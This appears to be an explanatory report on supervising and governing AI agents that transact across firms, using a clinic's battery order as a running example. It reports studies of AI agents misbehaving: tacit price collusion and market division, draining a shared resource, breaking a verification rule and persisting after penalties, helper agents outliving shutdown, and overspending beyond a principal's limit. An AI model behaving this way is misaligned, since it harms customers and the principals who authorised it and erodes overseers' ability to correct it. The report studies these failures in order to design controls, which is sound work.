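The clinic can turn some of its purpose into conditions that software can check. It could specify the battery's part number and allow express service only if stock is below a week's supply. Each condition prevents some useless purchases but also blocks some useful ones, such as a compatible battery from another maker at half the price. The clinic needs an agent with judgement because it can't list every consideration in advance.

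Another approach is to have software judge whether each action contributes to the task, as Zhou and Zhang's Task Shield does. They treat its answer as evidence of relevance, not as a grant of authority. This distinction is sensible because an action can be relevant without being permitted, as the €3,500 express delivery was, or permitted without being relevant. A relevance check could reasonably stop a purchase or refer it to a person, but it shouldn't be able to raise a limit. Information that an agent finds along the way can't grant authority either. A carrier's web page may list delivery at €3,500, but that doesn't authorise the agent to pay for it.

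### The other side has to agree too

The clinic can authorise its agent to spend the clinic's money, but only the supplier can authorise the agent to use the supplier's systems. The supplier might refuse to deal with agents at all, accept them only from registered customers, or let them check stock but not order. An action should go ahead only if the principal has delegated it and the receiving party allows it.

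Permission to contact an agent also does not include permission to trade with it. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SAGA, in which an agent allowed to contact another still needs authorisation for its later requests. They note more generally that a permission valid at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, an agent allowed to read a document might not be allowed to send it to anyone.

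Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, suggests that delegation should determine whom an agent acts for, and the platform's permission should determine where it may act. To make this workable, the paper proposes "Know Your Agent" standards, modelled on banks' identity checks, that would cover the agent's identity, its link to a principal, the limits of its authority, and a record of its behaviour. The supplier could then make an informed decision about the clinic's agent, but it could still refuse for commercial reasons. Chaffer worries that owners of large platforms could make properly authorised agents useless by shutting them out.

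With MCP or A2A, the receiving side can usually give or refuse consent by issuing or withholding a credential. An agent that shops through an ordinary website can avoid this step by using its principal's login. The website's operator then sees a known customer and may not realise that software is doing the shopping. The leading court case on the subject involved this situation.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

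The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find and buy something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user has agreed to all of this, but Amazon has not. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store.

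Much of the dispute was about identification. Browsers normally send websites a user-agent string, a short text that describes the software in use. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed the Assistant and allowed Amazon to block it. Makers who expect a refusal thus have a reason to hide their agents, and a better identity standard would not remove that reason. In a letter of 31 October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf that Perplexity had persistently refused to operate transparently, and demanded that it stop.

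Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban, on 9 March 2026. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation, which it did not have, regardless of what Amazon's customers had permitted.

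On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on whether agents may enter online platforms for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned as follows:

- The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool and can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
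- Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back.
- The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.
- The law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities against liability. Amazon's reading could also have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

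The court decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not rule on whether a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. In 2016 the same court had held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook users had agreed to take part. Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook.

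Smith also stressed that the ruling was narrow. The outcome might be different if Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers, and the ruling left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. According to a footnote, Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon soon took two steps that rely on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On 21 September, eleven days after the appeals court rejected a further attempt to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint. By then it had also started to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and to show Muse's users a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions they had accepted. Amazon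 objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment details.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compares the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Each comparison fits part of the case. Nobody expects a shop to approve its customers' browsers, but a browser doesn't choose what to buy. Amazon has good reason to want agents to identify themselves, since it can't investigate a faulty agent that looks like a customer. Its case for keeping out identified agents is weaker on the evidence so far. The appeals court found little proof that the Assistant had harmed Amazon's goodwill or security. Amazon also sells its own AI agents and earns money from advertisements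 that a shopping agent may ignore.

The case is now back in the district court. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. In the latest ruling, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads, which Amazon now has to prove (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December).

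## Who can supervise an exchange, and what can they see?

A credential can identify an agent, but someone still has to watch what the agent does and be able to stop it. The supplier's agent could present a valid credential and then book €3,500 of express delivery with nobody watching.

Five kinds of supervisor could watch the order. The table gives each one only the access that its role normally brings.

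| Supervisor | What it sees | What it can stop | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the company that runs an agent) | Its own agent's instructions, tool calls and messages | Its own agent, at any time | The agent's principal |
| Gateway | The traffic that passes through it | Any call that breaks one of its rules, before the call takes effect | The company that runs it |
| Registry that admits agents | What an applicant declares or proves on joining, and later complaints | Entry; it can also expel an agent | Its owner or members |
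| Human approver | Whatever the approval request shows | The action that is waiting for approval | Usually an employer |
| Outside auditor or authority | Records that the firms hand over, mostly afterwards | Little at the time; an authority may impose changes or penalties later | A client, or the public through the law |

Operators have the best view, but each sees only its own agent. The supplier can watch its agent book the express service, but the clinic loses the money, and the supplier may earn a margin on the delivery. Even an operator's power to stop its own agent has limits. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that helper agents can keep running after an operator shuts down the agent that launched them. They recommend passing the shutdown signal to the helpers and giving each one a time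 limit.

A registry controls which agents are admitted, and it can require each one to have an owner of record who can be contacted when the agent misbehaves. Otsuka and colleagues report that Singapore's cybersecurity agency already requires organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents. The quality of the check matters, as OX Security's malicious test entry showed. Even a careful registry would not see the clinic's order, because it checks agents at admission and does not monitor what they do afterwards.

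### One call through a gateway

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that checks an agent's actions before they run. *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for one part of the toolkit, describes a gateway between agents and MCP servers. Suppose the clinic installs one, and its agent calls the supplier's "place_order" tool to buy €18,000 worth of batteries.

1. **Identify the caller.** The agent presents a session token, which lasts an hour by default. The software checks that the token belongs to this agent and has not expired.
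2. **Check the lists.** The gateway refuses any tool on the clinic's deny list. If the clinic has written an allow list, the gateway also refuses any tool missing from it.
3. **Ask a person.** If the clinic has marked "place_order" as sensitive, the gateway sends the agent's name, the tool and the order details for approval. Only "approved" lets the call continue. "Pending" counts as a refusal, so an agent that calls while the purchasing manager is at lunch has to try again later.
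4. **Check the rate.** The gateway refuses the call if the agent has used up its allowance of calls.
5. **Forward the call** to the supplier's server.
6. **Record the decision,** whether the gateway allowed or refused the call. The entry holds the time, agent, tool, full order details, decision, reason and approval status.

When the supplier's server replies, the gateway scans the reply for hidden instructions, leaked passwords and personal data before the agent reads it.

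The specification requires components to refuse when something breaks, but some of its defaults are less strict. An empty allow list permits every tool that the clinic has not denied. If the software cannot reach the public database of security flaws, it returns an empty list, which looks the same as a clean result. The audit entry also does not have to include the name of the person who approved a call.

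The allowance in step 4 limits the number of calls, not the amount spent. A separate tool in the specification checks spending against a budget. For example, if an agent has spent €18,000 of a €20,000 budget and asks for another €3,500, the tool refuses. But the agent has to call this tool itself, and none of the gateway's checks require it to. The tool also approves any amount if nobody has set a budget.

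In the clinic's case, the gateway would correctly allow and record the €18,000 order. The supplier's agent then books the express service with the carrier's agent, and that message never reaches the clinic's gateway. A gateway at the supplier could inspect the booking but would not have the clinic's limit.

At the toolkit's launch, Microsoft (2026) claimed that its policy engine finishes 99% of checks in under 0.1 milliseconds. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) measured 0.03 milliseconds for the policy engine alone, which supports the claim. With trust checks, privilege checks and a tamper-evident log added, the delay was typically 0.07 milliseconds and no more than 0.42 milliseconds for 99% of actions. Writing the log accounted for about two-thirds of the typical delay.

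Microsoft ran the benchmark on one PC, inside a single program, with no network or disk access, and left out the gateway's scan of replies. A real gateway would be slower, but even one a hundred times slower would add little to a call to a language model, which Microsoft estimates takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds. The benchmark measured only speed, not how many harmful calls the toolkit would catch.

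### Three firms with three sets of records

Inside one company, a gateway can inspect every call if the company routes all its agents through it. Between companies, each firm logs its own part. A2A lets agents keep their internal workings private, and the supplier has good commercial reasons to hide how its agent picks carriers.

| Record | Clinic | Supplier | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The €20,000 limit and any approval by the manager | Yes | No | No |
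| The order for €18,000 of batteries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Why the supplier's agent chose express service | No | Only if its software logs this | No |
| The express booking for €3,500 | Not until the invoice arrives | Yes | Yes |
| When the lorry left and arrived | Arrival only | Only what the carrier reports | Yes |

An auditor with all three logs would still have to match them. The clinic's order and the carrier's booking have different task numbers, and only the supplier's log connects the two. If the supplier loses or withholds the connecting entry, the auditor has to infer the link between the order and the delivery from the batteries and the dates. The supplier also has the most to lose if the auditor finds that its agent overspent.

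*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for agents in different organisations, has the same division. The receiving firm's software checks who sent a request and what the request is allowed to do, then keeps its own log of the actions it allows. The clinic would therefore have to ask the supplier for its record of why it accepted the order.

No widely adopted standard makes the three logs match. Otsuka and colleagues find nothing that ensures such logs are consistent or even in compatible formats. The main conventions for recording what agents do come from a project called OpenTelemetry. In spring 2026, the research firm Forrester described them as still experimental and said they did not yet cover matching steps across different vendors' systems or recording which business policy applied to an agent (*Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack*, 2026).

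MCP's July 2026 version has since formally specified trace context, a reference that a request carries through gateways and later calls. An auditor could use this reference to match the three firms' entries if all three recorded it and passed it on. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force for a common audit format, in which each entry includes a digest of the previous one so that later changes can be detected. The draft is a proposal, and companies don't have to adopt it.

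*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates the agents) responsible for keeping records coherent across organisations. That works if one company directs the whole job. The clinic, the supplier and the carrier have no such layer, because each firm's agent passes work to the next.

Reid and colleagues propose that the firms agree beforehand on a shared identity system and a tamper-evident log, with each firm signing its own segment. They note that a signature commits a firm to its account of an action but does not prove that the action happened. The clinic could hold the supplier to its signed account but might still need the carrier's account to find out whether the supplier's was true.

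Joining the logs of one order would also not reveal patterns across many orders. Suppose a carrier's agent adds an unnecessary charge to one order from each of fifty suppliers. Each supplier sees only a single odd invoice. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring that combines data from all the participants. This could expose the pattern, but it requires the firms to share information about their business.

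Surveys suggest that many organisations cannot see their own agents' traffic well either. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee in which 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between agents. On average, the organisations surveyed monitored or secured only 47.1% of their agents, although 82% were confident they could govern them. Surapani and colleagues cite another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which 28% could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their environments.

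Gravitee sells software for managing this kind of traffic, and Strata sells identity software, so both companies benefit from alarming results. The questions are also strict, so an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten systems does not count towards the 28%. Surapani and colleagues go too far when they infer that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. The survey counted organisations rather than deployments, and many of the other 72% may be able to trace much of what their agents do.

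### Signed outputs and delegations

Ordinary logs can be incomplete or altered, so an auditor may want evidence that a firm cannot alter unnoticed. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes two kinds of signed record. Unlike delegation tokens, which an agent presents before it acts, these records are meant to let someone reconstruct events afterwards.

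The first kind covers outputs. When the supplier's agent sends a message, the supplier's server computes a digest of the exact text and signs it. The agent never holds the signing key, so a hijacked agent cannot sign on its own. If the supplier later denies quoting €45 per battery, the clinic can show the message and the matching signature.

The second kind covers delegations. When the supplier's agent passes the delivery to the carrier's agent, both firms sign a record of the handover. Someone who steals the carrier's key can't use it alone to fake a delegation from the supplier, because the record also needs the supplier's signature.

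Liu and Yu tested the design in several ways:

- They altered records in 27,000 trials, for example by removing a step or moving it to another chain. Their software rejected every altered record.
- They ran 30 tasks in which one agent found another's Agent Card over A2A, and the second agent called an MCP tool and wrote a reply with a language model. All 30 sets of records passed the check, and the software rejected a false claim made with a stolen key.
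- They created and checked 1,000 two-signature records on Amazon's cloud servers. All passed, and creating and checking a record took about 9 milliseconds in total.

The 30 tasks took 813 milliseconds on average with double signatures and 771 without any records. The difference is only a rough measure of the time the records add, because a simpler scheme with one signature took longer than either, at 826 milliseconds. Variation in the language model probably hid much of the effect. The test showed that the records work with A2A and MCP messages, but all the programs ran on one computer, so it did not show that three real companies could run the scheme together.

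The records have limits that better testing would not remove. If the supplier's agent writes, "The clinic has approved express delivery," the signature proves that the supplier's server sent the sentence, but not that it is true. The handover record proves that the supplier gave the carrier a job, but not that €3,500 was within the clinic's limit. Two firms that collude can sign a handover that never took place, and a dishonest server can sign any statement. The scheme also needs a registry that controls which keys are accepted, because otherwise an attacker could register as a new carrier and sign valid records.

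Some firms will have kept no usable records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) tests a method that uses signals in a joint text to work out which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. With all identity information removed, its accuracy at the level of whole agents was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. The method could give an investigator a lead, but it cannot establish whether anyone had permission to act.

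Another approach protects the gateway from its own operator. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) points out that a log is only as trustworthy as the party who keeps it. Siddique promotes cMCP, a system that checks each tool call inside a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot normally read or change. The processor signs a statement of which code and policy ran, and an outside auditor can verify this statement without trusting the operator.

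This would stop the supplier from swapping in a looser policy overnight and later showing the auditor the strict one, but it would not show that the strict policy was good. Siddique also acknowledges that researchers have extracted the signing keys from such processors with equipment costing under $1,000, although they needed physical access to the machine. In July 2026, cMCP was an early release for developers, and its records covered the gateway but not the tool server behind it.

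### Human approval at high volume

A purchasing manager who reviews every extra charge can consider things that no rule mentions, such as how soon the batteries will run out. But people who have to approve many requests approve most of them, including some they should refuse, so this kind of supervision may be less safe than it seems.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate does not prove that users are careless. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's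 automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic paid for this study and published it to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code. The decline over a session may partly reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. Even so, 13.6% is a very low refusal rate for commands chosen to look dangerous.

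A smaller study found less difference between people and software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action themselves let through about 40% of those 7, compared with about 46% for automated review and about 60% for a third group, who could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

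The advance rules failed mainly because people avoided committing to a decision. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Some may have liked what the agent proposed, which Yan would still count as overreach. The clinic's manager could similarly approve the €3,500 on purpose. But if the manager says yes out of habit, an "ask me" rule would not protect the budget.

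Approval requests that give more context help people reject unsafe actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden, as the express charge does when added to the price of the batteries. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests when an ordinary prompt described only the next step, and 24% when a display quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the steps so far.

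For the clinic, the ordinary prompt would be "Approve express delivery for €3,500?" The better prompt would add that this brings the order to €21,500 and that the limit is €20,000. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts rather than their arrangement. A plain list of the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the list and the better prompt could be due to chance. The better prompt also roughly doubled the typical decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take the manager nearly two hours.

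Users who get too many requests may stop reading them or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

Reid and colleagues suggest capping how many requests each reviewer handles and testing reviewers with planted bad requests. They would leave low-risk, reversible actions to software. The clinic could let software approve small delivery charges within the limit and send the manager only those that would exceed it. The manager would then have enough time to read each request. But this works only if the supplier's agent reports the charge before booking, which the clinic cannot force it to do.

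### Privacy, delay and power

A gateway can only check the details it can read, and Microsoft's specification puts the full details of each call into the audit entry. If the clinic ordered a battery for delivery to a patient's home, the log could contain the patient's name and address, which could then leak from any copy of the log. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* stores only a digest of the details, which keeps the address out of the log. Someone then has to keep the original, because an auditor can check a document against its digest but cannot recover the document from the digest. A digest also gives weak protection to a short, predictable value such as a price, because an outsider can compute the digests of likely prices until one matches.

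Software checks usually add little delay, but waiting for people or other companies can take much longer. Under Liu and Yu's double signature, the handover fails if the delegating firm's server does not answer. Reid and colleagues recommend a clearance period in which a principal can cancel a deal before it becomes final. A day's wait would have given the clinic time to reject the express charge, but it would also have delayed batteries the clinic might have needed urgently.

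Supervisors also gain power over the firms they supervise. Suppose an online marketplace ran one gateway for the clinic, the supplier and the carrier. It would see the clinic's limit and both prices, so it could stop the overspend as the governor of an electronic institution would. But it could also block the agents of competing firms, and it would know that the clinic was prepared to pay €20,000 for an order priced at €18,000, information any supplier would want.

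Registries can exclude firms for the wrong reasons. Otsuka and colleagues argue that strict admission favours organisations that can afford to manage credentials, whether or not they are more trustworthy. A small carrier with an honest agent might fail the requirements, and its customers might then deal with it through a route that nobody supervises. Siddique is similarly concerned that if companies using systems like cMCP come to rely on one commercial authority to vouch for their evidence, that authority gains some of the control that an open format was supposed to prevent.

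The clinic can keep some of this power by running its own gateway. The marketplace would ask the gateway whether each charge is acceptable and receive only a yes or no, so it would never see the €20,000 limit. The clinic would also have to restrict how often others can ask, because a supplier's agent could otherwise find the limit by proposing slightly higher charges until one was refused.

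## Can shared rules and penalties change how agents treat one another?

Most gateways and credential checks examine one request at a time, so agents can pass every check and still do harm through their overall behaviour. Suppose only two suppliers sell the clinic's batteries, and each supplier's pricing agent learns not to undercut the other because both earn more that way. The clinic will pay more, even though the agents have never exchanged a message. Economists call this tacit collusion. According to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), competition law may not cover it, because it targets agreements between people.

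Agents can also use up something they all need. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four language-model agents share a simulated energy reserve that regrows between rounds. Together, the agents needed 11 kWh a round. They kept the reserve healthy when it could regrow at least that much, but drained it when it could regrow at most 9.17 kWh. Within about seven rounds, it had fallen below the level at which it regrows fastest, and the agents then had to take more energy from the ordinary grid. Agents built on three model families all did this, although a calculation showed that the same four users could have sustained the reserve.

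Every request in that experiment was permitted. The agents could not communicate, and nobody had told them to preserve the reserve. A cap on each request would help only if whoever set it considered how much all four agents were taking.

### Why restraint pays two rival firms

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose each of the two suppliers can make a battery for €21, and the price in euros is

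P = 69 − Q

where Q is their combined monthly output in thousands. A supplier's profit is its output multiplied by (P − 21).

| Supplier A's output | Supplier B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 16,000 | €37 | €256,000 | €256,000 |
| 12,000 | 12,000 | €45 | €288,000 | €288,000 |
| 18,000 | 12,000 | €39 | €324,000 | €216,000 |

The first row shows the competitive outcome (the Cournot–Nash equilibrium), in which neither supplier can gain by changing only its own output. If both cut output to 12,000, each earns €32,000 more a month. The clinic then pays €45 a battery instead of €37, which adds €3,200 to the price of its 400 batteries. Its order is still valid and within its €20,000 limit.

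The third row shows why a supplier might stop limiting its output. Supplier A could earn another €36,000 in one month by raising its output to 18,000. But if B responds by producing more and both return to 16,000, A will have earned less by the third month than if it had kept limiting its output. An agent that expects this response has a reason to limit its output even without an agreement.

A penalty can remove that reason. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give this condition for deterrence:

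pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that evidence leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, €32,000 in the example. A fine of 35% of a colluding supplier's monthly profit would be €100,800. If the fine were certain, the supplier would keep €187,200, less than the €256,000 it would earn by competing. If the supplier expected a fine only one month in five, the average cost would be €20,160 a month, and colluding would still be more profitable. The fine deters collusion once its probability reaches about 32%.

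### How a governance graph works

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested such penalties in a repeated Cournot market with two firms and two products. Language models ran the firms, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The models received past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes from round to round, but could not message each other. Firms in this market can collude by each specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival.

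The penalties came from a governance graph, a public, machine-readable list of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm moves through it like this:

1. Every firm starts as "Active", in good standing.
2. A monitoring program, the Oracle, checks the market figures each round. It looks for firms that change output together, outputs that stay suspiciously similar, products that one firm dominates, and firms that specialise. It applies fixed thresholds and does not use a language model.
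3. If the figures cross the thresholds, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence. A second program, the Controller, can then move the firm to "Warning", which costs nothing.
4. If the pattern continues, the Controller moves the firm to "Fined". The fine starts at 35% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and can rise to 75% and then 100%.
5. A firm that persists can become "Suspended" and has to stop producing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
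6. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can return to "Active" after sustained good conduct. It can also earn a credit with two clean rounds and spend it to reduce its fine, which takes it through a short "Credited" stage.

The Controller can make only the moves listed in the graph, and it records each move and its evidence in an append-only log. Every round, each firm receives a notice of its own standing, its rival's standing, the kinds of behaviour being monitored, and what it can do to recover.

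The design borrows from electronic institutions, where a governor blocks forbidden actions. The Controller instead leaves the firm's output decision alone and, unless the firm is suspended, changes only what that decision earns. In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper on the theory, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain why. They doubt that training or written instructions can guarantee good behaviour once an agent has strong reasons to do something else. They also point out that agents can collude even when each follows its own instructions faithfully. They would therefore change the penalties and rewards that agents face, which does not require an agent to accept the rule.

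### What the experiment found

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three conditions, so there were 90 runs per condition:

- no governance;
- a written prohibition in each firm's prompt, which forbade collusion and market division and warned of possible monitoring, but carried no penalty;
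- the governance graph.

They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing two measures, concentration and specialisation, with their values in the competitive equilibrium for the same costs. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms split the sales equally and 1 if one firm makes them all. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. A run counts as severe if, for example, concentration is more than 80% above its competitive level.

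| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong (3) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Moderate (2) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Mild (1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| No evidence (0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall from 50% to 5.6%, is correct but covers only severe collusion. Strong and severe collusion together fell from 71.1% to 24.4%. No run in any condition reached the competitive level on both measures. The graph lowered the average score for all six pairings. The written prohibition had mixed effects and worsened GPT-5 Mini's score from 2.93 to 3.60.

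The firms did not always comply with the rules they were shown. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 by round 25 and faced a penalty rate of 100%, but still had no clean rounds.

This is good evidence that the whole package reduced market division, but it does not show which part caused the reduction. The notices also advised firms to diversify, and the other two conditions had no such ongoing feedback, so part of the improvement could come from the advice. The study scored firms on concentration and specialisation, the same patterns that triggered the fines, so a firm could improve its score without competing harder on price. Market shares alone also cannot show collusion, which *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* defines as depending on how each firm would react if the other broke the arrangement.

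### When penalties fail

Fines had little effect in a similar pricing experiment. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) had two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices while a third copy, the "Warden", imposed fines. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the price-setting copies scored 0.44 without the Warden and 0.39 with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

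The size of the fines probably explains much of this. They were generally a few percent of profit, while the firms' profit figures imply that nearly a fifth of their profit came from collusion. Fines that small would not satisfy the deterrence condition even if colluding firms were certain to be fined.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a penalty that grew with the accumulated overcharge. With a prompt that led to high prices, two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents scored 0.57 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. A written warning about monitoring reduced this to 0.24, and the growing penalty reduced it to 0.08. Adding a third seller with randomly chosen prices pushed prices below the competitive level. These results are exploratory, with only seven runs for each prompt and condition, but they suggest that a marketplace should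 consider admitting another supplier before it builds a system of fines.

Penalties may also come too late. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's programming work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log, but the message channel was too small to carry one. A reward for correct verdicts gave the agents a reason to accept anyway. Cahyono waited until both agents in a pair had accepted work without the complete log in two episodes, then continued from that point in several ways. The table shows how often both agents went on accepting unverified work.

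| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect on any of the three models. It was 10 points, the same as the reward for a correct verdict, so it may only have cancelled the gain from accepting good work. That can't explain why most pairs continued the behavior after the reward stopped, which seems to be due to their memory of earlier episodes.

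The agents in Cahyono's experiment had started to break the rule because they could not follow it and still do the job. The most practical remedy was to let them send complete logs. When Cahyono did this and planted faulty work, the agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Before it penalises anyone, the clinic could check whether its limit is high enough for ordinary deliveries. If the limit is too low, suppliers' agents will learn to get around it.

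### Who writes the rules

The idea of governing agents through institutions draws heavily on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied communities that share fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that many of these communities had managed their resources for centuries under rules they made themselves. Ostrom drew eight principles from the successful cases. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) lists these principles, which include monitoring, penalties that match the seriousness of the offence, and rules set by the people they affect. Researchers had built versions of them into electronic institutions by 2012, according to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026).

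The governance graph has monitoring and graduated penalties, but the firms had no say in its rules. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) tested whether agents would write good rules for themselves. In one of their three games, six agents received 10 tokens a round and could put them into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally. An agent could also spend one token to take three from another agent. Some groups proposed and voted on their own rules, while others had to follow rules that a search program had developed in advance.

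The imposed rules told agents to contribute everything and to punish those who did not. Groups under these rules scored 0.47 for productivity, survival and good conduct, against 0.38 for groups that wrote their own. In 30 runs across the three games, no self-governing group proposed that agents use their own resources to punish one another, though one of their rules did set a 5% penalty for low contributions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a possible reason: punishing uses up the punisher's resources, so each agent would rather leave it to someone else.

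The imposed rules also had a weakness, because agents under them kept contributing even when this lost the group tokens. When Niranjani and colleagues changed the multiplier to 0.75, every 10 tokens contributed returned only 7.5 to the group. Agents under the imposed rules then scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.51 for groups with no rules. A marketplace that fixed its penalties in advance would therefore need a way to revise them when conditions change.

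### Would it work outside a simulation?

The Oracle's task was easier than any real supervisor's. It had data on every firm's output, and the experimenters knew the costs and the demand formula, so they could calculate what competition would look like. Nobody has such a formula for batteries, and real suppliers may specialise for good reasons, for instance because one makes batteries more cheaply and the other syringes. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose thresholds meant to keep false alarms low, but they do not report how often the Oracle would have flagged honest firms.

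There is little evidence from live networks. *MoltNet* (2026) finds that agents on the social network Moltbook object when posts break a community's norms. Of 60 communities that discussed a type of automated post that had not spread to their own pages, 30 complained about it. But a complaint does the offender no harm, so this is weak evidence about the effect of penalties.

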